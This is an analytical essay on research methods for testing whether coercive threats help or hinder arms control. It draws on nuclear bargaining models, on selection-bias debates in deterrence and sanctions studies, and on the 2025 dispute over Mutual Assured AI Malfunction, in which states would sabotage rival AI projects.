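# Research designs for testing whether coercive threats help or hinder arms control

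## The question and why it is hard to answer

Governments try to stop rivals from building dangerous weapons mainly by threatening them with sanctions, sabotage or attack, or by negotiating limits with them. Many do both, often with the same rival within a few years. International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether the threats make an agreement more or less likely. A threat may push a rival to negotiate, or it may ruin a deal that patient talks would have produced. Most of the research concerns nuclear weapons, but a parallel argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has been going on since 2025.

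### The dispute over sabotaging AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, examines the security risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost any mental task. It argues that a state with sole control of such AI could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, attacking a data centre. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack in kind. The parallel is loose because, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out, nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation while MAIM relies on preventive sabotage.

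Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, extend the argument to negotiation. They argue that states will be slow to let foreigners inspect their data centres without a strong reason, and that a standing threat of sabotage gives them one. The threat would also make an agreement enforceable, because states could disable a project that cheated. Wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt that nobody could enforce. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to announce a ladder of responses, discuss red lines (the thresholds of AI development that would provoke sabotage), and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that a rival would read as escalation. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. The simplest version of the scheme needs no treaty, while the more stable versions include verification.

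The best-known critics work at RAND, an American research organisation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", since neither side could tell when the other had reached the critical point. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that the threat is hollow because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He proposes that both countries formally promise to leave each other's AI projects alone. He also had ChatGPT summarise his position, and he endorses its summary that threats of disruption encourage secrecy and arms racing.

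How much a government would risk over this depends on whether superintelligence leads to world domination, which is the first premise in Wildeford's outline of the MAIM argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Mazarr doubts that premise because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take a middle position in *Against racing to AGI*. They think deterrence might slow development and allow more time for safety research, but might also lead a government to fire missiles at a data centre that it wrongly believes houses its rival's most advanced project.

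Hendrycks and Khoja, like Mazarr, argue from states' incentives and from analogy. None of them reports a test of whether threatened states negotiate more readily than others. Such a test needs terms that mean the same thing in every case.

### The terms

A *coercive threat* is a stated or implied promise to harm another state unless it does, or refrains from doing, something. For example, a government makes one when it says it will bomb a neighbour's reactor unless the neighbour stops building it. This definition includes threats made in self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja object to the word "coercive" because they regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They may be right about who is to blame, but how such threats affect negotiations is still an open question.

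*Deterrence* is a threat meant to prevent an action that has not begun, as when an alliance warns that an attack on one member will mean war with all of them. *Compellence* is a threat meant to make a state stop or reverse something it is already doing, as when the United States demanded in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove missiles it had already shipped to Cuba. MAIM is deterrence when it is aimed at an intelligence recursion that no state has started. It is compellence when it is aimed at a training run already under way, and the target can then comply only by visibly backing down.

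A *sanction* is an economic or political penalty that one state imposes, or threatens, to change another's policy, such as refusing to buy a country's oil until it stops enriching uranium. An *assurance* is the promise, stated or implied, that the harm will not follow if the target complies. In the oil example, the assurance is a commitment to resume purchases once enrichment stops. Threats depend on assurances because a state that expects to suffer whether or not it complies has no reason to comply. The point goes back to Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War strategy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) restates it as two requirements, credible restraint if the adversary cooperates and a credible threat if it defects. An *inducement* goes beyond an assurance by offering something new, such as shared technology.

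*Negotiated limits* are restrictions that rivals agree to place on a weapon or technology, whether or not by treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement for AI, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the parties do not trust each other, the draft relies heavily on *verification*, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping to the limits. In nuclear arms control, for example, inspectors measure how much uranium leaves an enrichment plant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which lets a state find out whether its rival is cheating, from enforcement, which makes the consequences of cheating worse.

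### How a threat could help, and how it could harm

The simplest way a threat can help is by making a government worse off without a deal. A government that would happily carry on as before may reconsider if that means losing its oil revenue or data centres. Rehman and colleagues argue that this reasoning is flawed for AI, because a state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or its rivals wreck it, so the threat adds little reason to agree. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to race would have to divert resources from research to protection, and might switch to less alarming methods. Their reply is a better reason to think threats can slow a programme than to think they bring its owners to negotiate.

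Threats can also show resolve. Rivals often misjudge how much the other side cares, and a government that risks a crisis to make its point shows that it cares a good deal. MAIM's escalation ladder is partly meant to do this, with limited interventions that signal rising discomfort and the possibility of worse to follow. Threats can also provide the enforcement that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, and they can give negotiators more time if they slow a programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this extra time in deterrence's favour, provided that deterrence does not undermine cooperation in the meantime, but whether it does is the question in dispute.

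Threats can also hinder arms control by causing resentment. A concession that would have done a leader little political harm in a private bargain becomes humiliating after a public ultimatum. The threat also strengthens hardliners in the target state, because it supports what they have been saying about the rival and makes colleagues who favoured talks look naive. A government may also fear that compliance will bring no reward. Once it gives up its programme, it loses its bargaining power, and only the other side's word prevents new demands.

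Secrecy may be the most damaging response, because verification needs openness. An attacker could use the list of data centres that a state gives inspectors to choose targets. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect checks on AI to require deep access to military and economic secrets, because civilian and military systems are often functionally identical. A state that fears sabotage has one more reason to refuse that access. Supporters of MAIM can answer that their scheme asks for visibility from the start, but a state will leave its projects in view only if it believes the assurance.

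Some evidence that looks decisive fits both accounts. If a threatened state dispersed its data centres, built bunkers for them and dismissed demands for transparency and talks, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as ample confirmation of belligerent intent. But a state that only wanted its industry to survive an attack might behave in much the same way. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure to calm the rivalry.

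### The stages of agreement

An arms control agreement comes about in stages, and a threat may not affect every stage in the same way. Four stages are worth counting separately: opening talks, signing terms, carrying out checks, and keeping to the limits. The invented figures below compare 1,000 disputes without threats and 1,000 similar disputes with them.

| Stage reached | Without a threat | With a threat |
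|---|---|---|
| Talks opened | 400 | 800 |
| Terms signed | 200 | 400 |
| Checks carried out | 160 | 160 |
| Limits kept | 128 | 128 |

In this imaginary world, threatened governments enter talks twice as often as others, and half of all talks end in a signed agreement whether or not there was a threat. But threatened states have learned to hide things, so after signing they admit inspectors 40 per cent of the time instead of 80. Three researchers could count correctly and still reach different conclusions because they measure different outcomes. One who counts signatures will find that threats double the chance of agreement. Another, who starts from signed agreements and counts how many led to inspections, will find that threats halve the chance of inspection. A third, who counts only limits kept, will find no effect.

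The opposite pattern is also possible. Threats might stop leaders from opening talks, because they cannot risk looking weak, yet make the few who do sign comply. Part of the disagreement over MAIM arises because the two sides are looking at different stages. Hendrycks and Khoja's enforcement argument is about maintaining existing limits, while the hair-trigger that Rehman and colleagues fear would do its damage before anyone had signed.

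### Why threatened states differ from the rest

Judging whether a threat helped or harmed requires comparing what happened with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the threat, with everything else unchanged. No one can observe the counterfactual, so researchers use other disputes for comparison, usually ones without a threat. This comparison is difficult because governments do not make threats at random.

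Governments tend to threaten states whose weapons programmes are advanced, because those programmes alarm them most. Advanced programmes are also harder to bargain away, because the state has spent more on them, more officials have built careers on them, and the weapon is closer to completion. A programme's progress is therefore a *confounder*, something that affects both whether a government makes a threat and how the dispute ends.

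An example, again with invented numbers, shows how badly this can mislead. Of 100 programmes, 50 are early and 50 are advanced. Threats have no effect, and 60 per cent of early programmes end in an agreement, compared with 20 per cent of advanced ones. Governments threaten 10 of the early programmes and 40 of the advanced ones. Of the 50 threatened programmes, 14 (28 per cent) end in an agreement, compared with 26 (52 per cent) of the 50 that are not threatened. Threats appear to cut the chance of an agreement almost in half only because governments mostly threatened advanced programmes, which were less likely to end in one anyway.

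The remedy is to compare programmes at similar stages of development. This requires researchers to know how far each programme had got, which governments conceal. The timing of the measurement also matters, because a threat may frighten a state into speeding up its work. If it does, adjusting for progress measured after the threat will leave part of the threat's harm out of the estimate.

*Reverse causation* is a separate error, in which the outcome, or the expectation of it, produces the supposed cause. A government may turn to threats because talks over an advanced programme have failed. If the records give only the year, they don't show which came first, and the failure looks like the threat's result. The error can also make threats look effective, when a government issues one because it has learned that the target is about to concede. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect a related loop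 in AI, where a state that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to start. The rival's racing would then seem to justify the policy that set it off. Selection bias makes these errors worse, since a state that gives way before anyone makes a threat may never enter the record.

### Three comparisons

Studies also differ in what they compare a threat with. The broadest comparison is with no threat, which bears on whether a government should threaten at all. But researchers must specify what "no threat" means, because a threat might work better than silence but worse than a formal promise of non-interference, which is what Mazarr wants. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers another possible comparison. It proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, while leaving the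 pace of American progress alone.

Comparing *threats alone with threats plus assurances or inducements* helps a government that has already decided to threaten and wants to know how. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list as an open research question what could move states from mutual threats of sabotage to a verified agreement. They suggest credible promises of non-aggression or a share in the benefits of AI. Even if combining threats with such offers worked well, this would not show that the threat was necessary, because the offer might have worked by itself. To find out, a study needs some cases in which the target receives the offer without a threat.

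The comparison of *threat against threat carried out* concerns what happens after a government acts. The two groups differ from the start, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, and the states that are attacked are disproportionately the stubborn ones. An attack can set a programme back but also weaken the target's reason to comply, because part of the threatened harm has already been done. Under MAIM, threats and attacks are even harder to separate, because the lower rungs of its escalation ladder are themselves acts of sabotage, some of them covert. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the culprit. That may be true, but unattributed sabotage is less promising for negotiation, because a government that does not know who damaged its project does not know whom to approach or what would prevent the next attack.

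Most of the precedents cited in this debate are attacks that were carried out, rather than only threatened. Barnett and Scher cite the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of the German bomb project in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American preemption against Iran. These cases show that states attack each other's weapons projects, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the threat of an attack would have brought any of the targeted governments to an agreement.

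## What bargaining models predict about threats and agreements

The historical record can show that a threat came before an agreement, but not why the target signed. To build a formal model, a researcher specifies the players, their options, what each knows and how much each values every outcome, then works out what self-interested players would choose. If states reason this way, certain patterns should appear in the record. A model cannot prove that threats help or harm, because the researcher chose its assumptions. But researchers can use it to decide what to look for and, often, to identify which assumption a disagreement depends on.

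### When a target gives in

Suppose a government demands that a rival stop a weapons programme. Let L be the loss the rival would suffer from punishment, c the cost to it of complying, p the chance of punishment if it defies, and q the chance of punishment if it complies. Defiance costs the rival pL on average. Compliance costs c + qL, because the rival gives up the programme and may suffer anyway. It therefore complies only if

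(p − q)L > c

If L = 100, c = 30 and p = 0.6, the left side is 50 when q is 0.1. This is more than 30, so the rival complies. When q is 0.4, the left side is only 20, and the rival defies. The threat is equally severe and credible in both cases, but the rival is less confident in the second that compliance will spare it.

The inequality formalizes an argument from Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), which builds on Schelling's point about assurance. Pauly complains that scholars have mostly taken assurance for granted. They assume that punishment also harms the punisher, so a government that has got what it wanted has no reason to punish. In the notation above, they set q at zero and study p and L.

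Pauly gives several reasons why q may be well above zero. The threatening government may have already decided on war and be using its demands as cover. It may back several demands with the same sanctions, so that conceding one brings no relief. It may lose control of the decision to an ally or a legislature that wants more than it does. A concession can also reveal past cheating, which may provoke the government to punish a target that has just started to cooperate.

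Making a threat more believable increases some of these dangers. Pauly calls this the *assurance dilemma*. A president who recruits allies and gets a law passed to make sanctions look serious cannot then lift them alone. Suppose such efforts raise p from 0.6 to 0.9 and q from 0.1 to 0.7. The left side of the inequality falls from 50 to 20, and a rival that would have complied with the weaker threat defies the stronger one.

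Harsher punishment can make up for a weak assurance, but only to a degree. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, the rival complies once L exceeds 150. Pauly likewise expects targets to take larger risks to escape worse punishments. But once q is as high as p, no punishment is severe enough, because the left side is zero or less. A policy of maximum pressure can therefore fail even when the rival believes the threat.

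In the inequality, q is fixed, but complying with weapons limits usually means letting the other side inspect, and what the inspectors learn may make punishment more tempting.

### Why monitoring can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model why rivals arm when they could save the money by agreeing to the division of spoils that their arms would have produced. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove this fear by opening its territory to inspection, so they ask why states so often refuse.

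In the model, state A, which does the monitoring, and state B, which might arm, bargain in rounds over a disputed good. In each round A either takes a costly action, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the good. The costly action stands for anything A might do on its own, including invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, covert efforts to topple B's government and an arms build-up to match B's. If A makes an offer, B first opens or closes itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms, which costs money and succeeds only some of the time. A may then detect the investment, and is more likely to if B is open. Openness may also help A fight B, since inspectors can gather targeting information or recruit agents.

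Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or responds by going to war or arming itself. B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide that it is arming. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that A already knows B is arming.

A deal has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B does not try it. The *security requirement* is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack than honor the deal. If A's satellites and spies are good enough, B can stay closed to inspection and the security requirement does not arise. Otherwise the deal needs a level of inspection that meets both requirements, and such a level may not exist. If inspection gave A no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however much B was tempted to cheat. Coe and Vaynman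 find a similar result when both states can arm, except that a deal then fails if inspection is too dangerous for either state.

One test of the theory covers three periods, including the years between the world wars. In those years, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. The same powers never agreed to limit armies and air forces, which governments could expand quickly using civilian factories and conscripts. Checking those limits would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France, its ally, to find out. A state can therefore reject inspections even when no one has threatened to attack it, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that a threat did harm.

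The Cold War cases compare failed talks with later successes. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when checking it would have required inspectors. The later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded after satellites could count missile launchers from space. Talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled between 1980 and 1983, when the United States was asking for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which its own officials eventually decided they could not accept at home. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators settled for narrower access and a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory without exposing the design of permitted ones. The superpowers still had nuclear weapons aimed at each other in 1987, so a standing threat does not rule out inspections if negotiators can design them well. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and it is hard to separate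 the effect of the new inspection plan from that of the new Soviet leader. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that leadership transitions and other domestic upheavals can themselves make arms control possible.

Iraq is the case closest to the question of coercion. During the 1990s the United States imposed sanctions on Iraq, struck it from the air and supported plots against Saddam Hussein, while demanding proof that he had given up his weapons programmes. To get that proof, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected his life. American intelligence officers penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used the inspections to contact plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials worry that admitting inspectors will endanger the regime, and nearly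 all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces or security sites. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, so for most of this time it had no active programme to protect.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspection if it had been safe to do so, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. This goes further than their evidence, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and a United States determined to remove Saddam might have rejected even perfect proof. The case better supports a narrower claim, that attempts to overthrow the regime made inspections much harder for it to accept. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure does not show how much of the spending a safer form of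 inspection would have prevented.

### What a threat of attack does in this model

Coe and Vaynman do not study threats separately from the costly actions behind them, so the argument here is inferred from their equations and is not one of their results. In their model, both sides already know each other's options and how much each would gain or lose, so an announcement alone would change nothing. A threat matters if it reflects a real change in what A can do, such as new bombers or a way into B's computer networks. MAIM fits this description because *Superintelligence Strategy* bases it on means of attack that states already have, such as cyberattacks.

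The security requirement shows where such a change enters. When attacking an inspected B is A's most tempting way to break the deal, Coe and Vaynman's condition, with simpler letters, is

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W is what A expects to gain from attacking B while B is open to inspectors, V is what B expects without a deal, and N is what B expects from a conflict once it has its new weapons. The cost of investing in arms is k, the chance that the investment succeeds in one round is λ, and δ is the weight both players give to the next round. The right side is the total value of lasting peace, which must be large enough to give A at least what it could get by attacking and B at least what it could get by shutting out the inspectors and arming.

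A threat makes B's future without a deal look worse, so V falls. This lowers the left side and makes a deal easier to reach. But if the threat depends on A's ability to strike, inspectors will help A aim, so W rises and a deal becomes harder to reach. If V falls by v and W rises by w, the threat helps on balance only when (1 − λ)v is larger than w. Since λ is small in the model, the threat must, roughly, reduce the value of B's future without a deal by more than it increases A's temptation to attack.

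Suppose, for illustration, that lasting peace is worth 100 in total, that A could get 50 by attacking B while B is under inspection, and that B could get 45 by expelling the inspectors and arming. These add up to 95, which is less than 100, so a deal is possible. A threat of sanctions that lowers B's figure to 35 without changing A's reduces the total to 85, which makes a deal easier. A threat of air strikes might also lower B's figure to 35, but if inspectors' reports raised A's figure to 70, the total would be 105 and there would be no deal. Coe and Vaynman treat sanctions and strikes as equivalent because both are costly ways for A to protect its position. But the two may affect inspections quite differently, because air strikes require knowing where a facility is, while enforcing sanctions usually does not.

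A heavier penalty discourages cheating only to the extent that A can detect it, so a threat does little to prevent cheating when monitoring is weak. A threat that leads B to hide its facilities may therefore weaken the deterrent meant to enforce the deal.

Some evidence suggests that governments have worried about this. A top secret 1963 paper for the American arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman cite, identified the main Soviet objection to inspections as the military risk that access to Soviet territory could give the United States new targets and help it destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. The paper records what American analysts believed about Soviet motives, which is weaker evidence than a Soviet document would be. Iran later made a similar complaint about nuclear inspectors.

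Barnett and Scher's conditions for a stable regime of mutual sabotage create the same tension for AI. AI projects would need enough security to keep non-state groups from getting their models, but not so much that rival governments couldn't see their progress and sabotage them. In the model's terms, this deliberately keeps W high, which makes the security requirement harder to meet.

### Preventive war and the price of a programme

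Other models start with a state that is about to grow stronger and a rival that could attack first. Some predict that a threat leads to agreement and others that it makes agreement unnecessary, mainly because their assumptions about what the rival can see differ.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that a state would not start building a weapon if a rival could observe every step, because the rival could threaten certain punishment. In Coe and Vaynman's summary, arming and preventive war happen only when the rival is unsure whether the state is arming. They accept the logic but object that secrecy is a choice, since the state could let inspectors in. They argue that it does not do so because the rival cannot promise to leave it alone afterwards.

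Spaniel (2019), in *Bargaining over the Bomb*, adds the option of offering the state concessions to stop building. If the rival can credibly threaten preventive war, the state does not build and the rival has no need to offer anything. If weapons cost too much, the state does not build them either. Agreements appear between these extremes, where the rival immediately offers concessions worth about as much as the programme and the state accepts. The rival keeps making concessions because the state could resume building if they ended. Here too, the threat of war works only if the rival sees the programme in time to attack it. When the threat works, no agreement follows, so a researcher who counted only agreements would record its success as a failure.

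*Give peace a (second) chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) finds that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without it. Deals come either early, when the weapons programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes the programme is close to success, but rarely in between. The prospect of sanctions can enforce an early deal, whereas a late one depends on the prospect of immediate conflict. The late deal must also be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early offer and continue its programme. A threat can therefore produce a deal while also encouraging the target to hold out for better terms. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

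This result makes it harder to adjust statistically for the fact that threats tend to fall on advanced programmes. A researcher who assumes that each step towards a weapon lowers the chance of a deal by the same amount will get the wrong answer if the chance falls and then rises again. Researchers need to make separate comparisons for early, middle and late programmes.

Bas and Coe's predictions also differ from Spaniel's for programmes that no rival can credibly threaten to punish. Bas and Coe expect no deals in these cases, because the rival would tolerate the weapon. Spaniel expects some, provided that weapons are affordable and the rival has something to offer. A well-documented agreement reached without a credible threat of attack or sanctions would count against the idea that threats are necessary.

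Threats that depend on poor information can also end in war by mistake. In their earlier model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe assume that a rival sees a programme's progress imperfectly and will not attack once the state has the bomb. The rival therefore waits until the weapon seems imminent. Because progress and its discovery both depend partly on luck, the state may get the bomb before the rival expects it, or the rival may attack a programme that was nowhere near success. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the paper, adds that sabotage and better means of preventive attack could encourage some states to seek weapons even as they discourage others. Sabotage might do this by slowing a programme, which lets the rival postpone an attack and makes starting the programme safer.

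Benson and Wen (2012) compare a world in which states can arm secretly with one in which inspectors can verify what they do. Inspections lead to peace without nuclear weapons in most circumstances, but in a few, both sides are better off if the rival is left in doubt. If threats lead states to hide their programmes from inspectors, they move those states towards the world of secret arming, which Benson and Wen find more dangerous.

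### Predictions that researchers can check

A state that blocks inspectors may be cheating or afraid of an attack. Looking at which sites it closes helps distinguish these motives, but a single building can hold both a weapons programme and a leader's bodyguards, as in Iraq.

A more useful comparison is between limits that a rival can check from outside and limits that need inspectors. Ordinary hostility or stubbornness should make both kinds of agreement less likely. If threats of attack hinder agreements through their effect on inspections, they should reduce agreements that need inspectors much more than the other kind. This comparison removes at least some of the confounding, but weapons that satellites can count also differ in other ways from weapons that they cannot. The table lists it with other patterns that would favour one account over the other. The cases compared in each row should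 be similar apart from the difference described.

| Comparison | If threats help | If threats harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after a rival becomes better able to strike | The target accepts more inspection | The target restricts access, especially at sites worth bombing |
| Threats of sanctions and threats of attack that would hurt equally | Verified agreements are about equally common | Verified agreements are rarer under threats of attack |
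| Limits checked from outside and limits that need inspectors | Threats of attack make both more common | Threats of attack make mainly the second kind rarer |
| The same threat with and without a believable assurance | The assurance adds little | The target concedes only with the assurance |
| Before and after a threat ends | The target loses interest in a deal | The target opens more sites |

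## Selection bias in records of threats and crises

Testing these predictions requires a list of cases, but most lists include a case only after a crisis, sanction or treaty has occurred. They omit the weapons programmes that a threat discouraged and the talks that it prevented. This omission can cause *selection bias*, the error that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. This bias can make a useful threat look ineffective or a harmful one look effective. Political scientists worked out much of this while debating a related question, whether threats prevent attacks in a crisis.

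### Thirty-four successes or two

In the 1980s Paul Huth and Bruce Russett assembled 58 crises in which one state, the defender, threatened to fight on behalf of another state that a third had threatened. They judged that the defender's threat had succeeded in 34 of them, almost 60 per cent. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, objected that the data were not valid. According to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of the cases and counted at most two of those as successes.

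Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what counts as successful deterrence, but not on how to tell whether a government had meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as troop movements and official statements. Lebow and Stein wanted documents and other historical evidence, because governments move troops for many reasons. They rejected most of the crises for lack of proof that the challenger seriously intended to attack or that the defender seriously intended to fight. Huth and Russett replied that this method had no rules that another researcher could apply without knowing how each crisis ended. They also pointed out that the only clear success Lebow and Stein accepted, an American threat that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, was a threat to cut off economic aid, so it did not belong in a study of military threats.

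Part of the problem was how to define success. At Munich in 1938, Hitler gave up an attack on Czechoslovakia, partly because he feared war with Britain and France, and received the Sudetenland in return. Huth and Russett coded this as a failure of deterrence, while Lebow and Stein at first coded it as a partial success. Fearon argues that neither label fits, because threats and concessions together stopped the attack. Researchers who study arms control face the same difficulty when a state accepts limits after receiving both a threat and an offer. They can at least record the threat, the offer and the terms separately instead of giving the case a single label.

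### Why believable threats fail more often in a crisis

Lebow and Stein took the low success rate as evidence that leaders in a crisis are subject to psychological biases and ignore warnings. Fearon shows that rational leaders could produce the same record. His explanation depends on the difference between *general deterrence*, which keeps a state from making a challenge at all, and *immediate deterrence*, which tries to stop a state that has already made one. Huth and Russett's crises contain only immediate deterrence, because when a state made no challenge for fear of resistance, there was no crisis to record.

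A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers political damage at home, which political scientists call an *audience cost*. Leaders who care little about the disputed issue will therefore make a challenge only if resistance looks unlikely. When the defender looks ready to fight, the leaders who still make a challenge are mostly those who care enough about the issue to risk a war.

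The defender can follow the same reasoning. It has little to gain from bluffing against a determined challenger, so any counter-threat it makes is probably sincere. But the challenger expected this resistance and went ahead anyway, so it learns little from the counter-threat. A challenger that expected no resistance is more likely to be an opportunist. The defender may then be bluffing, and the bluff has a good chance of working. Across many crises, the most believable counter-threats will therefore fail most often. Making a threat more believable would still help in any one crisis, and Fearon does not claim that credibility causes failure.

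This would explain the gap between the two counts. Lebow and Stein discarded crises in which the threats looked half-hearted, which left those in which both sides were most determined and deterrence was least likely to work.

German policy before two crises illustrates the argument. In 1903 Germany sent gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, after American officials had indicated that they would not object to force as long as nobody took territory. When the United States then massed its fleet in the Caribbean, Germany agreed to arbitration, although President Theodore Roosevelt probably would not have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, backed Austria against Serbia while privately putting the odds of Russian intervention at about even. Russia's military preparations convinced him that it would fight but did not make him back down. Britain's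 warning was less believable but moved him more. Soon after it reached Berlin on 29 July, he cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, though by then it was too late. Fearon calls this evidence supportive rather than decisive, since it rests partly on guesses about what an earlier British warning would have done.

*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, which is connected with Fearon (1994), also looks for the pattern in Huth's data. If challengers choose their crises, any advance sign that the defender would fight should be associated with failed threats once a crisis begins. Alliances and geographical closeness were both associated with failure. Arms transfers also fit the argument, but in reverse, because they were associated with defenders who did not fight and with threats that worked. Trade did not fit, because defenders that traded heavily with the threatened state were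 more likely to fight and their threats were also more likely to succeed. Three indicators out of four is reasonable support, but the exception matters because the argument should apply to any sign of commitment that a challenger could see in advance.

### Two invented records

The same selection bias can affect records of weapons programmes. A government that starts a programme despite a believable threat of attack has already shown that it will risk being attacked.

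| | Without threats | Under threat |
|---|---|---|
| States that could start a programme | 100 | 100 |
| Programmes started | 40 | 15 |
| Programmes abandoned | 8 | 3 |
| Programmes that continue | 32 | 12 |

The threats deter 25 states from starting a programme, which cuts the number of continuing programmes from 32 to 12. A researcher who studies only existing programmes would find that 20 per cent are abandoned with or without threats, and wrongly conclude that threats make no difference. The bias would be worse if the 15 governments that start under threat were unusually determined, as Fearon's argument implies. If only one of them gave up, the abandonment rate would fall to about 7 per cent, and threats would seem to make states more stubborn, even though only 14 programmes would continue instead of 32.

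Selection can also hide harm. In a second invented example, 50 rival governments could negotiate limits on a weapon. Without threats, 30 of them open talks and 18 sign an agreement, a signing rate of 60 per cent. Under threat, only 20 open talks and 15 sign, a rate of 75 per cent. A study that includes only governments that opened talks will find that threats make negotiations more productive, even though there are three fewer agreements. If the 20 governments that still came would have signed the same 15 agreements without a threat, the threat only kept away ten others, three of which would have signed.

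To avoid both mistakes, a researcher needs the number of states at the top of the table, before any of them decided whether to start a programme or open talks. With a record that begins at a later stage, a researcher can trace what happened to the cases in it but cannot count those that the threat kept out of the record.

### Counting threats that governments never carried out

The study of economic sanctions has a similar gap. A standard collection of cases by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott suggests that about a third of sanctions succeed, but it consists almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argues that most successes should come before governments impose sanctions. Sanctions cost both sides money, so a target that would rather concede than suffer them has good reason to do so as soon as it believes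 the threat.

Security disputes are a poor place to check how often threats succeed, because targets want to hide that they gave in and governments that made threats want to hide that they backed down. Drezner instead studied American disputes over trade, labour standards and environmental rules, where the law often requires officials to announce a threat before acting on it. In 69 per cent of the 195 episodes he found, the United States never imposed sanctions. It won significant concessions in 66.7 per cent of those episodes, compared with 41.7 per cent of the episodes in which it did impose sanctions.

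Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) seem to find the reverse in *Talking to the Hand*, which examines 625 threats of sanctions that governments made between 1945 and 2005. Only 21.4 per cent of the threats brought even partial compliance before sanctions began, while 32.6 per cent of the sanctions that followed succeeded. Much of the contradiction comes from how the two studies count threats. Drezner moved an episode out of the threat group if the target defied the threat and the United States then imposed sanctions, which excluded many failed threats. Morgan and Kobayashi kept such cases in. Under Drezner's method, the threats in their data succeeded in 134 of the 340 disputes that ended without sanctions, or 39 per cent, which is higher than the 32.6 per cent for imposed sanctions. If Drezner's data are counted Morgan and Kobayashi's way, 90 of his 195 threats succeeded, or 46 per cent, which is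 only slightly above his rate for imposed sanctions.

Recording threats is therefore an improvement, but the gap between threatened and imposed sanctions is weak evidence of how well threats work, because neither study shows what the targets would have done without a threat. Drezner's disputes also concern matters such as fishing and import rules. He defends comparing them with security disputes by arguing that both follow the same sequence of threat, response and punishment. The sequence may be the same, but the comparison is less convincing when it comes to the stakes, since a government that changes its fishing rules does not make itself easier to attack, as one that gives up weapons might.

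### Starting from everyone who might have acted

A better remedy is to begin with every state that could have entered the record. Huth and Russett (1993), in *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, outlined such a design. They start with pairs of long-standing rivals and ask when one begins a militarized dispute, so years of peace also count as evidence. The design still leaves out states that threats or good relations kept from becoming rivals.

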